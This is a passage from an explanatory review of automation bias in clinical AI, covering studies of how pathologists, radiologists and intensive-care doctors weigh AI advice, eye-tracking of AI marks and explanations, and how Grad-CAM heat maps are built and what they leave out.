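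This objection is right about the term "anchoring bias", because a researcher who uses it has to show that the advice changed the doctor's judgment more than its accuracy justified. But a patient with heart failure is still misdiagnosed even if the doctor's trust in the pneumonia alert was reasonable.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Pathologists make this estimate before some genetic tests, which need enough tumour DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample with too little tumour DNA, the test may give a false negative.

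Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with help from an AI. The screen now showed the AI's percentage, example images as an explanation, and marks on the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers used a real model and planted no errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

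The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with it from 15.3 to 12.2. To estimate how much the AI's answer had influenced people, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression, which finds the combination of the first estimate and the AI's percentage that best predicts the final estimate:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's percentage

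The two coefficients work much like weights, so the AI's answer counted for nearly as much as the person's own. The average normalised weight was similar, at 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect.

They also counted how often the AI changed a decision that could matter to a patient. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so they treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, a participant switched to the AI's side of the threshold after first disagreeing with it. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The paper's headline 7% rate of automation bias comes from those 38 cases.

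The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the first estimate was right and the AI was wrong must be higher. These changes did more harm than good even though the average error fell. This is possible because an estimate can become much more accurate without crossing the 25% line, and a small error near the line can put it on the wrong side.

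### Anchoring or averaging?

The experiment can't show whether the participants anchored or averaged sensibly. A weight of 0.44 on the AI's answer is slightly below the 0.5 that would be ideal if a participant and the AI were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated. Rosbach and colleagues report that some participants consistently outperformed the AI and others did worse, so the ideal weight would have differed from person to person. Someone much less accurate than the AI should have given its answer more weight than 0.44, and someone much more accurate should have given it less.

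The 38 overturned judgements are a useful measure of harm from wrong advice, but they don't settle the question either, because even a pathologist who used the advice sensibly would sometimes be misled by it. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, the pathologist correctly says 20%, and the AI says 40%. If she averages the two, she ends at 30%, on the wrong side of the cutoff. Averaging might still be her best policy over a hundred samples.

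A more basic problem is that nobody judged the images twice without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, so some of the estimates would have changed anyway. Random change can even produce a regression result like this one. Suppose the true percentages vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's answer all differ from the truth by unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the pathologist never sees the AI's answer, the regression will give that answer a coefficient of about 0.42, because her second estimate and the AI's answer are both close to the truth.

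That example is extreme, because an image that misleads a pathologist once will probably mislead her in the same way again. The AI probably influenced the participants, since their estimates became more accurate when they had it. (Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the round with AI always came second.) But an unknown part of the 0.44 is not due to the AI's influence.

The same problem affects an encouraging result in the paper's appendix. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may reflect regression toward the mean rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI will often be closer to the truth on images where the first estimate was unusually poor, and a second attempt at those images would tend to be better with or without help. Tversky and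 Kahneman describe flight instructors who were misled by this effect. Pilots usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after criticism for a rough one, so the instructors concluded that praise was harmful.

A better design would have some participants repeat the task without the AI, to measure how much estimates drift on their own. It could also show some participants a number they know is random. Movement towards that number would be anchoring in the original sense, because participants would have no good reason to average it with their own estimate.

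### Time pressure

If people adjust too little because adjusting takes effort, hurrying them should make anchoring worse. Rosbach and colleagues found some support for this. The AI's coefficient was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, and the average normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

But relying more on the AI may be sensible under a countdown. The participants' unaided estimates were less accurate when they had only 10 seconds, and people ought to give more weight to advice when their own judgement is worse. Noisier first estimates would also increase the weight on the AI's answer in the regression, even if the AI's actual influence stayed the same.

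Wrong advice overturned right answers in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

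Other research on time pressure is mixed. The workers in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment were more likely to reject the AI's planted errors when they had 25 seconds instead of 10, but Collins points out that the result appears to be barely significant. In a second experiment, the conditions that led workers to reject more of the AI's wrong predictions also led them to reject more of its correct ones. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automated aids under time pressure and another in which they relied on them less. They add that pathologists usually feel hurried because they have too many cases, not because each case has a time limit.

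### Experience and confidence

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed a more striking effect of experience. The 27 radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Before the test cases, they read 10 practice mammograms on which every suggestion from the supposed AI was correct.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Bias score, suggestion too high |
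|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that tested such a system mostly on easy cases might conclude that junior radiologists with AI were as good as senior ones.

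Part of each drop reflects the help radiologists got from correct advice on the comparison mammograms, rather than harm from wrong advice. The 10 practice cases also gave them a reason to trust the AI, as the practice trials did for Rastogi's workers, so the results show how far radiologists will follow a system that has just been right ten times in a row. Some of the less experienced radiologists may have been right to think the AI was more accurate than they were.

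Experience had a smaller effect among the pathology participants. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four experience levels, from under 5 years to over 15, and the normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each level. The predicted difference between the least and most experienced was therefore 0.18, but only two people had under 5 years' experience. Both studies fit the idea that people with firm knowledge of their own are harder to anchor, as with the price of toilet paper. They fit sensible averaging equally well, since it is usually reasonable for experts to give advice less weight. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that experienced pathologists may reject accurate advice.

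Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, though this result was borderline significant. Those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the AI may lead people to align with it. Agreeing with the AI could also have made participants more confident, since they rated their confidence after giving their answers.

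### An early test of explanations

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) used the weight of advice to test whether an explanation makes people move further towards the AI's prediction. They recruited 31 healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' medical histories and estimated each patient's chance of soon having a heart attack. The AI then predicted a heart attack, and the participant could revise the estimate. For one patient, the screen showed only the prediction. For the other, it also coloured the past illnesses that had influenced the prediction and gave a short written summary.

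The median weight was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. Participants didn't report trusting the explained advice more, and their confidence didn't rise more either. Many disliked the explanation, and one doctor complained that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process". So an explanation can change what clinicians do even when they are dissatisfied with it.

The AI was right about every patient in the experiment, so any movement towards its answer was an improvement. The results therefore can't show whether the explanation would also have made people follow wrong advice. That possibility is more worrying, and later experiments with heat maps had to test it.

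The measure also had problems. The AI gave only a yes or no, which Panigutti and colleagues counted as 100%, so a participant had to be certain of a heart attack to score 1. Two of the three participants whose answers they discarded had first estimated 100%, which would have made the formula divide by zero. The formula ignored direction, so a participant who moved from 60% to 40% after the advice scored 0.5, the same as one who moved from 60% to 80%.

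### Before or after one's own reading

Panigutti's participants could compare the advice with their own estimate, but the emergency doctor has to form her only opinion while she can see the AI's answer.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who received advice before making a guess with people who received it afterwards. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of these studies, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the other half guessed first and could then revise their guess. The advice was the median guess of another group, so it was fairly good. People who received it first had less confidence in it and tended to move their guesses away from it, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away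 effect.

In another study, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was extreme, such as an estimate of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. This time, those who saw the advice first stayed too close to it. Adjustment explains both why people move away from good advice and why they stay too close to bad advice. Almost any adjustment to a good answer makes it worse, and people who start from a very bad answer are likely to stop before they have adjusted far enough.

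People who guessed first were more accurate overall. They became confident in advice that was close to their guess and followed it, but they tended to ignore advice that was far from their guess. Both groups did better than people who had no advice.

The participants were members of the public guessing strangers' ages, and they believed the advice came from another survey taker. A doctor can't move slightly away from "pneumonia" as she could from a number, so the tendency to shift away from the advice may not apply to her unless she is estimating a probability. A completely wrong diagnosis is more like the extreme advice, and the results for extreme advice favour reading the film before seeing the AI's answer.

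When a doctor reads a case before seeing the AI's answer, her own answer becomes an anchor. Yaniv argues that people who already hold an opinion weigh other people's advice in a biased way. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, her first reading may lead her to reject advice she ought to take, so whether human-first reading is a good remedy depends partly on their relative accuracy.

The order also affects how well a published weight of advice applies to her. Researchers need a first estimate to calculate one, so most of these figures describe people who had made up their minds before they received the advice. The pathology participants were unusual because they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and the AI's percentage was on the screen when they looked at the images again. Their situation is closer to hers in the emergency department, although she has never seen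 the man's film before.

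## How marks on an image direct the eye

Anchoring could affect the emergency doctor even if her screen showed only "Pneumonia, 87%". The red patch may also change which parts of the X-ray she examines and how long she spends on each.

### From first glance to decision

Doctors search a medical image in roughly five steps, though they go back and forth between them. When the image appears, the doctor forms an overall impression in well under a second, and may already sense that the lower right lung looks too white. She then scans the image, because only the centre of the eye sees fine detail and she can't make out a hairline crack in a rib while looking at the heart. Her eyes jump from place to place, with a pause, called a fixation, after each jump. During a fixation she may recognise something, such as a thin dark line that could be a broken rib. Finally, she decides whether the line is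 a fracture or the edge of an overlapping shadow.

A coloured mark can affect every step of a clinician's reading of a chest X-ray. She can see a large red patch over the lower right lung from the corner of her eye, so it becomes part of her first impression, and she will probably look at it first. The patch attracts more and longer fixations to that area, which leaves fewer for the ribs unless she spends longer on the film. It can help her recognise a faint shadow that she would have passed over, although a solid overlay may also hide detail she needs. When she decides what the film shows, the patch is a reason to take that shadow seriously, but she may also treat the lack of a patch elsewhere as a reason to dismiss anything else.

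If the man has a broken rib and she misses it, she may have made any of three errors:

| Error | What an eye tracker would record | How the display could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| She never looks at the fracture | No fixation on or near it | She studies the red patch and then stops searching |
| She looks but doesn't recognise it | A short fixation | She glances at the ribs while thinking about infection |
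| She recognises it but dismisses it | Long or repeated fixations | She assumes the software would have marked a real fracture |

Researchers commonly use how long a viewer looks at an abnormality to distinguish failing to recognize it from making the wrong decision about it. The rule is rough, because a long look at a rib may mean that something next to it puzzled the viewer.

All three errors can happen without any software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% of them missed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, that the researchers had inserted into the last scan. In studies cited by *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 16% to 27% of cancers found between screening rounds had left some sign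 on the earlier films. Readers had overlooked some of these signs and noticed but dismissed others.

Asking the doctor afterwards won't reliably show which error she made. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people who had just examined a scene for three seconds did no better than guessing when asked to mark where they had looked. This is a good reason to record eye movements instead of relying on memory.

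### Prompts in older software

Software marked mammograms for radiologists long before the current generation of AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs put a prompt on each region with suspicious features, and the radiologist was supposed to look there and decide whether the abnormality was real.

Researchers have studied the effects of wrong and missing prompts since at least 2004, when Alberdi and colleagues examined incorrect CAD output in mammography. *The message matters* summarises later experiments, including one by Drew and colleagues. A prompt in the right place reduces the number of cancers people miss. But when the software fails to mark a cancer, or marks the wrong area, people miss more cancers than they do without the software. Something about using the software therefore makes them worse at finding what it overlooks.

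Part of the explanation may be that a prompt leads people to search the marked area first and the rest of the image less thoroughly. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers this account, but also reports an experiment in which participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when a prompt was wrong. Those participants had found the mass, so the wrong prompt seems to have influenced their decision as well. The same laboratory has seen this effect in some of its experiments but not all.

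In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall if they searched the mammogram before seeing any prompts. Both they and the comparison group eventually saw prompts on every image, which suggests that early prompts interfere with searching. However, the participants who searched first also had a second chance to look at each image, which may explain some of the improvement.

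### Why no mark can act as an all-clear

A reader who relaxes when she sees no mark is responding to real evidence. In a hypothetical example, six in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and an AI marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the normal mammograms. About 895 of the 1,000 women have unmarked mammograms, and on average 0.6 of those women have cancer. The risk for a woman with an unmarked mammogram is therefore about one in 1,500, compared with one in 167 for all the women screened.

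That one woman now depends entirely on the reader to find her cancer. If the reader also searches less carefully because there is no mark, nobody is likely to find it. The reader will get very little feedback, because she could skim 1,500 unmarked mammograms, be wrong about one, and perhaps not hear about it for years.

The absence of a mark also gives no information about conditions the software doesn't look for. A tool that detects only pneumonia will leave the man's ribs unmarked whether or not one is broken, so the lack of a mark there has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a fracture. A doctor who doesn't know exactly what the tool covers may still feel reassured about the ribs.

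### Ten mammogram readers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how experienced readers respond when a modern AI is wrong. *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with a commercial AI product, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

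The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed the cancer: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI missed the cancer: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| AI raised a false alarm: median specificity | 21% | 39% |
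| AI raised a false alarm: length of fixations | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

The typical reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers without the AI, but only five or six with it. All four differences in the table were statistically significant. The abstract gives no confidence intervals, and with ten readers and 14 cases of each kind they would probably be wide.

The readers' gaze changed far less than their accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without any marks. Over 25 seconds, the drop in the fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract reports them for the false alarms.)

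Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that "reduced search effort" led to undetected lesions. They could be right, since losing a single fixation matters if it would have landed on the cancer. But a fixation rate for a whole case doesn't show where the readers looked. They may have looked at the cancers as often as before and dismissed them because they were unmarked, which would be a failure of decision rather than search.

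Readers raised fewer false alarms when the AI wrongly marked normal mammograms, although earlier research on CAD had found that wrong prompts lead readers to raise more. Without AI, the typical reader correctly cleared only three of the 14 normal cases, so the mammograms that the software wrongly marked also looked suspicious to people. With the AI's marks on the screen, the typical reader cleared five or six. On one normal mammogram, reproduced by AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers wrongly reported a suspicious area without AI. Only two did so with the AI, which had given its three marks scores of 35, 35 and 10. Readers may have concluded from a score of 35 that the area probably wasn't cancer.

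Alternatively, the readers may have been less willing to call anything cancer in the second round. This would have lowered their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raised their specificity on the false alarms, which is what happened. The AI could have caused this shift if readers stopped reporting areas that worried them once they saw that it had not marked them, but so could something unrelated to the AI. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody read the cases twice without the AI.

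The mix of cases also made cancer unusually common among unmarked mammograms. The AI gave a negative result in 20 cases, and 14 of those women had cancer, compared with one in 1,500 women with a negative result in the hypothetical screening programme. Trusting a negative result would be reasonable in that programme but not in this test. If readers in the programme also found 71% of the AI's missed cancers unaided and 39% with AI, using it would make them miss about two more cancers per 10,000 women screened. Correct marks could easily help them find enough extra cancers to outweigh that loss.

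But the loss could grow if the AI got worse and nobody noticed. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine. Taib's readers had limited experience working with AI, so the study doesn't show how months of good performance by the AI would affect them.

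### Narrower and wider searches

Radiologists can look at less of an image without becoming less accurate. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and their time looking at lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

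Moving attention away from normal tissue does no harm when the cancer is inside the mark, but the same shift could be harmful when the cancer is somewhere else. An average over all cases mixes the two situations. Gommers also told DOTmed, a trade news site, that low AI scores seemed to reassure readers, who moved more quickly through normal cases. This fits the suggestion that Taib's readers treated a low score as evidence against cancer.

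Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays with three readers, boxes around suspicious areas helped the readers find lesions sooner and led them to look at the lesions for longer. But the readers also covered more of the lungs and took longer overall. The study was too small to be conclusive, and it did not test boxes in the wrong place. Taib and colleagues also found longer reading times with more marks, from a median of 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. A reader with a fixed time for each film would have to spend less time on other parts of the reading.

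### Looking at explanations

If explanations such as heat maps and written rationales work as intended, doctors should look at them carefully when the advice is wrong, and those who do should be more likely to reject it.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, reports that participants consulted the heat map frequently, often before the AI's suggestion, but made little use of numerical explanations. The researchers suggest that experts use explanations that resemble the way they already think, and radiologists are used to thinking about images. Their preference for heat maps therefore need not come from the bright colours.

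Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed skin lesions with an AI. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 magnified images, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. They first saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. In a later phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that highlighted parts of the lesion and described their features in words. Webcams tracked 51 of the dermatologists, and a more precise eye tracker was used for the other 25.

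The dermatologists' average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. They saw the explanations after the round with the diagnosis alone, so some of the gain may reflect practice or memory of the images.

The gaze results depended on whether a dermatologist ended up agreeing with the AI:

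| Average fixations per image | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked at more places when the screen had more on it. In both phases, they also made five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as extra mental effort, because a dermatologist who doubts the AI may go back over the lesion to check.

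These figures don't establish that careful looking protects people from bad advice. A dermatologist who overruled a correct diagnosis also counted as disagreeing. A difficult lesion could cause both more looking and more disagreement, even if neither affected the other. The figures also count all fixations on an image, not just those on the explanation. When Chanda and colleagues analysed only the cases the AI got wrong, they found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

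### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this question more directly in an intensive-care simulation, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. They observed 19 doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a large AI screen. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

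After the doctor chose the doses, the screen showed the AI's recommendation and four explanations at once. One listed the patient data that had most influenced the advice, and another gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The doctor could then revise the prescription. The experimenters had invented all the advice, and for two of the six patients it was a dangerous overdose or underdose.

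Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, making an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. The average explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This increase of about a quarter was not statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

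The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the eye-tracking data did not show that the explanations helped them do it. The number of fixations had no clear relationship with the weight of advice, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Neither this experiment nor the one with dermatologists showed that looking at an explanation predicted rejecting bad advice.

However, the experiment was a poor test of what a good explanation could do. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they were not reliable information about its safety, and doctors had little reason to study them when the dose looked wrong. Doctors could probably recognise an extreme dose from their medical training alone. A better test would include subtler mistakes by the AI, which a doctor might not notice unaided, and explanations that contain evidence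 of those mistakes.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports similar results from a physical simulation. Doctors paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but their attention to the explanations did not differ. They stopped unsafe advice more often, but not always. These results may not be independent confirmation, because Nagendran and colleagues mention their own accompanying paper on safety, which may be this one.

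The doctors in Nagendran's study rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 on average. But individual doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore be misled about which parts of the screen its doctors read.

### What gaze can prove

Eye tracking can give strong evidence that someone did not read a line of text. If the emergency doctor's gaze never came near the small grey warning about portable X-rays, she can't have read it, provided the tracker was working properly. But she can notice the large red patch from the corner of her eye, so it could influence her even if she never looked directly at it.

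A fixation on the warning is weaker evidence. It shows that she could have read the words, but she may have found them confusing, discounted them, or been thinking about something else. Chanda and colleagues point out that eye tracking can't measure why a person looked at something.

Raw fixation counts can also mislead, because a paragraph needs more fixations than a simple chart and a large item will attract more looks than a small one by chance. Nagendran and colleagues corrected for size by comparing each item's share of a doctor's gaze with its share of the doctor's view. The vital-signs monitor received 12.5 times as much gaze as its size would predict, the AI screen 6.5 times, the paper chart 1.6 times, and the mannequin 1.3 times. However, the doctors assessed each patient before the advice appeared, so these totals don't show what they neglected afterwards.

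People can also look at the same things and treat them differently. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, trainee doctors received either a correct or an incorrect suggested diagnosis. They took longer over cases with an incorrect suggestion, but did not look significantly longer at the information relevant to the incorrect diagnosis. Selective accessibility predicts extra attention to evidence that fits the suggestion. Either the suggestion had no such effect here, or it changed how the trainees interpreted the evidence rather than how long they looked at it.

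Gaze data are therefore most useful alongside a record of what people decided, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* also argues. To test whether doctors use the small print, an experimenter could show half of them "Performance is lower on portable X-rays" and the other half "Performance is the same on portable X-rays", and keep the rest of the screen the same. If both groups give the same average estimate of pneumonia, the line had no detectable effect. The eye tracker can then show whether most of the doctors never looked at the line, in which case moving it somewhere more prominent might help, or looked at it but did not change their estimates.

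## How a heat map is made and what it leaves out

A series of calculations produces the red patch on the emergency doctor's screen, and several of them discard information. Developers can choose among many methods. One widely used method is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced for ordinary photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

### Grad-CAM step by step

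Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors. For an X-ray, the last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, one for each detector. A cell in a feature map has a high value where that detector responded strongly. One detector might respond to hazy areas and another to thin curved lines, but the network learns these roles in training, and many detectors respond to patterns a radiologist couldn't name.

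The network combines the feature maps into a class score for each possible finding, and the software converts that score into a percentage. To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would change if one cell of a feature map changed slightly. This quantity is called a gradient. The average of the gradients across a feature map gives that map's weight:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

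Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient for that cell. The sum runs over all Z cells in the map. A stronger response from this detector raises the pneumonia score if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

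L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

L is the heat map, and the sum runs over all the feature maps. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, converts the numbers into colours and lays them over the image.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of 0.5, and the second is [[0, 3], [1, 0]] with a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1.0]]. Replacing the negative values with zero gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]], so the bottom right cell is the brightest, the top left is half as bright, and the other two are blank.

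Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values to show only what raises the score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. Removing these values makes sense for finding the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but in a diagnosis the negative cells are evidence against the disease.

### One picture, three levels of confidence

Before adding colour, software commonly divides every cell by the largest value in the map, so the hottest cell is always 1 and red. If every detector in the example had responded a tenth as strongly, the heat map would be [[0.05, 0], [0, 0.1]]. Dividing by 0.1 gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], the same picture as before.

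The class score would be different. Some networks compute it by averaging each feature map and adding up the weighted averages. In these networks, the cells of the weighted sum, before the negatives are removed, add up to the class score, apart from a fixed constant. The table takes this constant to be zero and converts the score into a percentage with the usual formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). The last column uses the original responses but changes the second map's weight from −0.2 to −0.5.

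| | Original example | Responses ten times weaker | Stronger evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left cell | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Top right cell | −0.6 | −0.06 | −1.5 |
| Bottom left cell | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right cell | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Class score (sum of the cells) | 0.7 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| Confidence score | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| Heat map after rescaling | [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]] |

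All three patients get the same red patch, although the model considers pneumonia likely in one, as likely as not in another and unlikely in the third. With this kind of rescaling, the redness shows only which part of each image contributed most to the model's prediction, so a doctor can't use it to compare patients.

In the commercial system that Hong and colleagues tested, however, the colour does show the score. A doctor can't tell from the picture alone whether its colours show the score or have been rescaled for that image. Researchers also rescale heat maps. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) normalises the map for each image and keeps only the top 20% of values before measuring how much of the heat lies over the lungs.

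The arithmetic in the table also means that, for networks of this type, the map before negative values are removed is just the class score spread over the image, so it can't be independent evidence that the score is right (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*).

### From 49 squares to a smooth cloud

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes a chest X-ray system whose network produces 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells each. A Grad-CAM heat map made from them has 49 values. If the X-ray shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm across, much larger than a small lung nodule or a hairline crack in a rib.

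The software fills in the pixels between the centres of the 49 cells with weighted averages. If one cell has a value of 1 and its neighbour 0, the pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5, and the pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 0.75. The doctor therefore sees a smooth cloud with a core and a soft edge, much like a real patch of infection, instead of 49 squares. The intermediate values come from averaging, not from closer examination of the film. This method always puts the brightest point at the centre of one of the 49 cells.

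The edge of the cloud also depends on the value below which the developer stops colouring. Between those two cells, a cut-off at half the maximum would put the edge 2.5 cm from the hot cell's centre. Selvaraju and colleagues used a cut-off at 15% of the maximum to draw boxes around objects in photographs, which would put the edge at 4.25 cm. The shadow on the film could end at either distance, or elsewhere, and the heat map would look the same.

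Some heat maps use finer grids, such as the Grad-CAM maps of mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), which had cells of about 6 mm. Newer methods may still need to enlarge their maps. *DD-CAM* (2026) selects the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the network's decision, but it still enlarges them to fit the image, and the paper lists the resulting imprecision as a limitation.

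### What the red patch leaves out

Even a perfectly sharp map would show only where something raised the score. The emergency doctor can't tell from it whether the network responded to the density of the lung, a blurred edge or an electrode lead across the man's chest. Grad-CAM adds all the feature maps into one picture, which doesn't show which detectors were responsible.

A network may also rely on a feature that has no medical relevance to the diagnosis. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn that a tube means a collapsed lung, and it will then do badly on patients who don't have a tube yet and most need a diagnosis. A heat map might reveal this if the tube lies well away from the collapsed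 part of the lung, but not if the two overlap.

Some clues have no specific location in the image. Arun and colleagues note that the look of a portable X-ray may suggest that the patient is in hospital, which could be associated with pneumonia. If the network used that clue for the elderly man, the heat map could not mark it as one spot on the film.

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which removes the evidence against the diagnosis from the map. In the last column of the table, the two blank cells lowered the score by 2.0, more than the coloured cells raised it. A blank area can therefore mean either that the area had no effect on the score or that it counted strongly against the diagnosis. The man's doctor sees only the map for pneumonia, but software could show the negative values in another colour or add a separate map for heart failure, since Grad-CAM can explain the score for any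 finding the network was trained to detect.

### Faithfulness and agreement with radiologists

Heat maps are commonly judged on faithfulness and agreement. A map is faithful if the areas it marks drive the network's output, and it has good agreement if those areas match the disease as a radiologist would outline it. A map can be faithful even if the model is bad, since faithfulness only measures whether the map shows what drives the model's output.

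The University of Michigan's age model was presented as a pneumonia model, but its heat maps highlighted bone, so they matched poorly with any outline of pneumonia. If the model used bone to predict age, the heat maps were faithful, and the mismatch was a useful warning. A developer who adjusted the heat map method until it highlighted the lungs would improve the match but remove that warning.

Jaheen had three kinds of network classify 1,345 mammography images containing cancer, and checked whether the hottest point of each Grad-CAM map lay on the cancer or within 5 mm of it. It did for 58% of cancers in breasts with little dense tissue, but only 44% in dense breasts.

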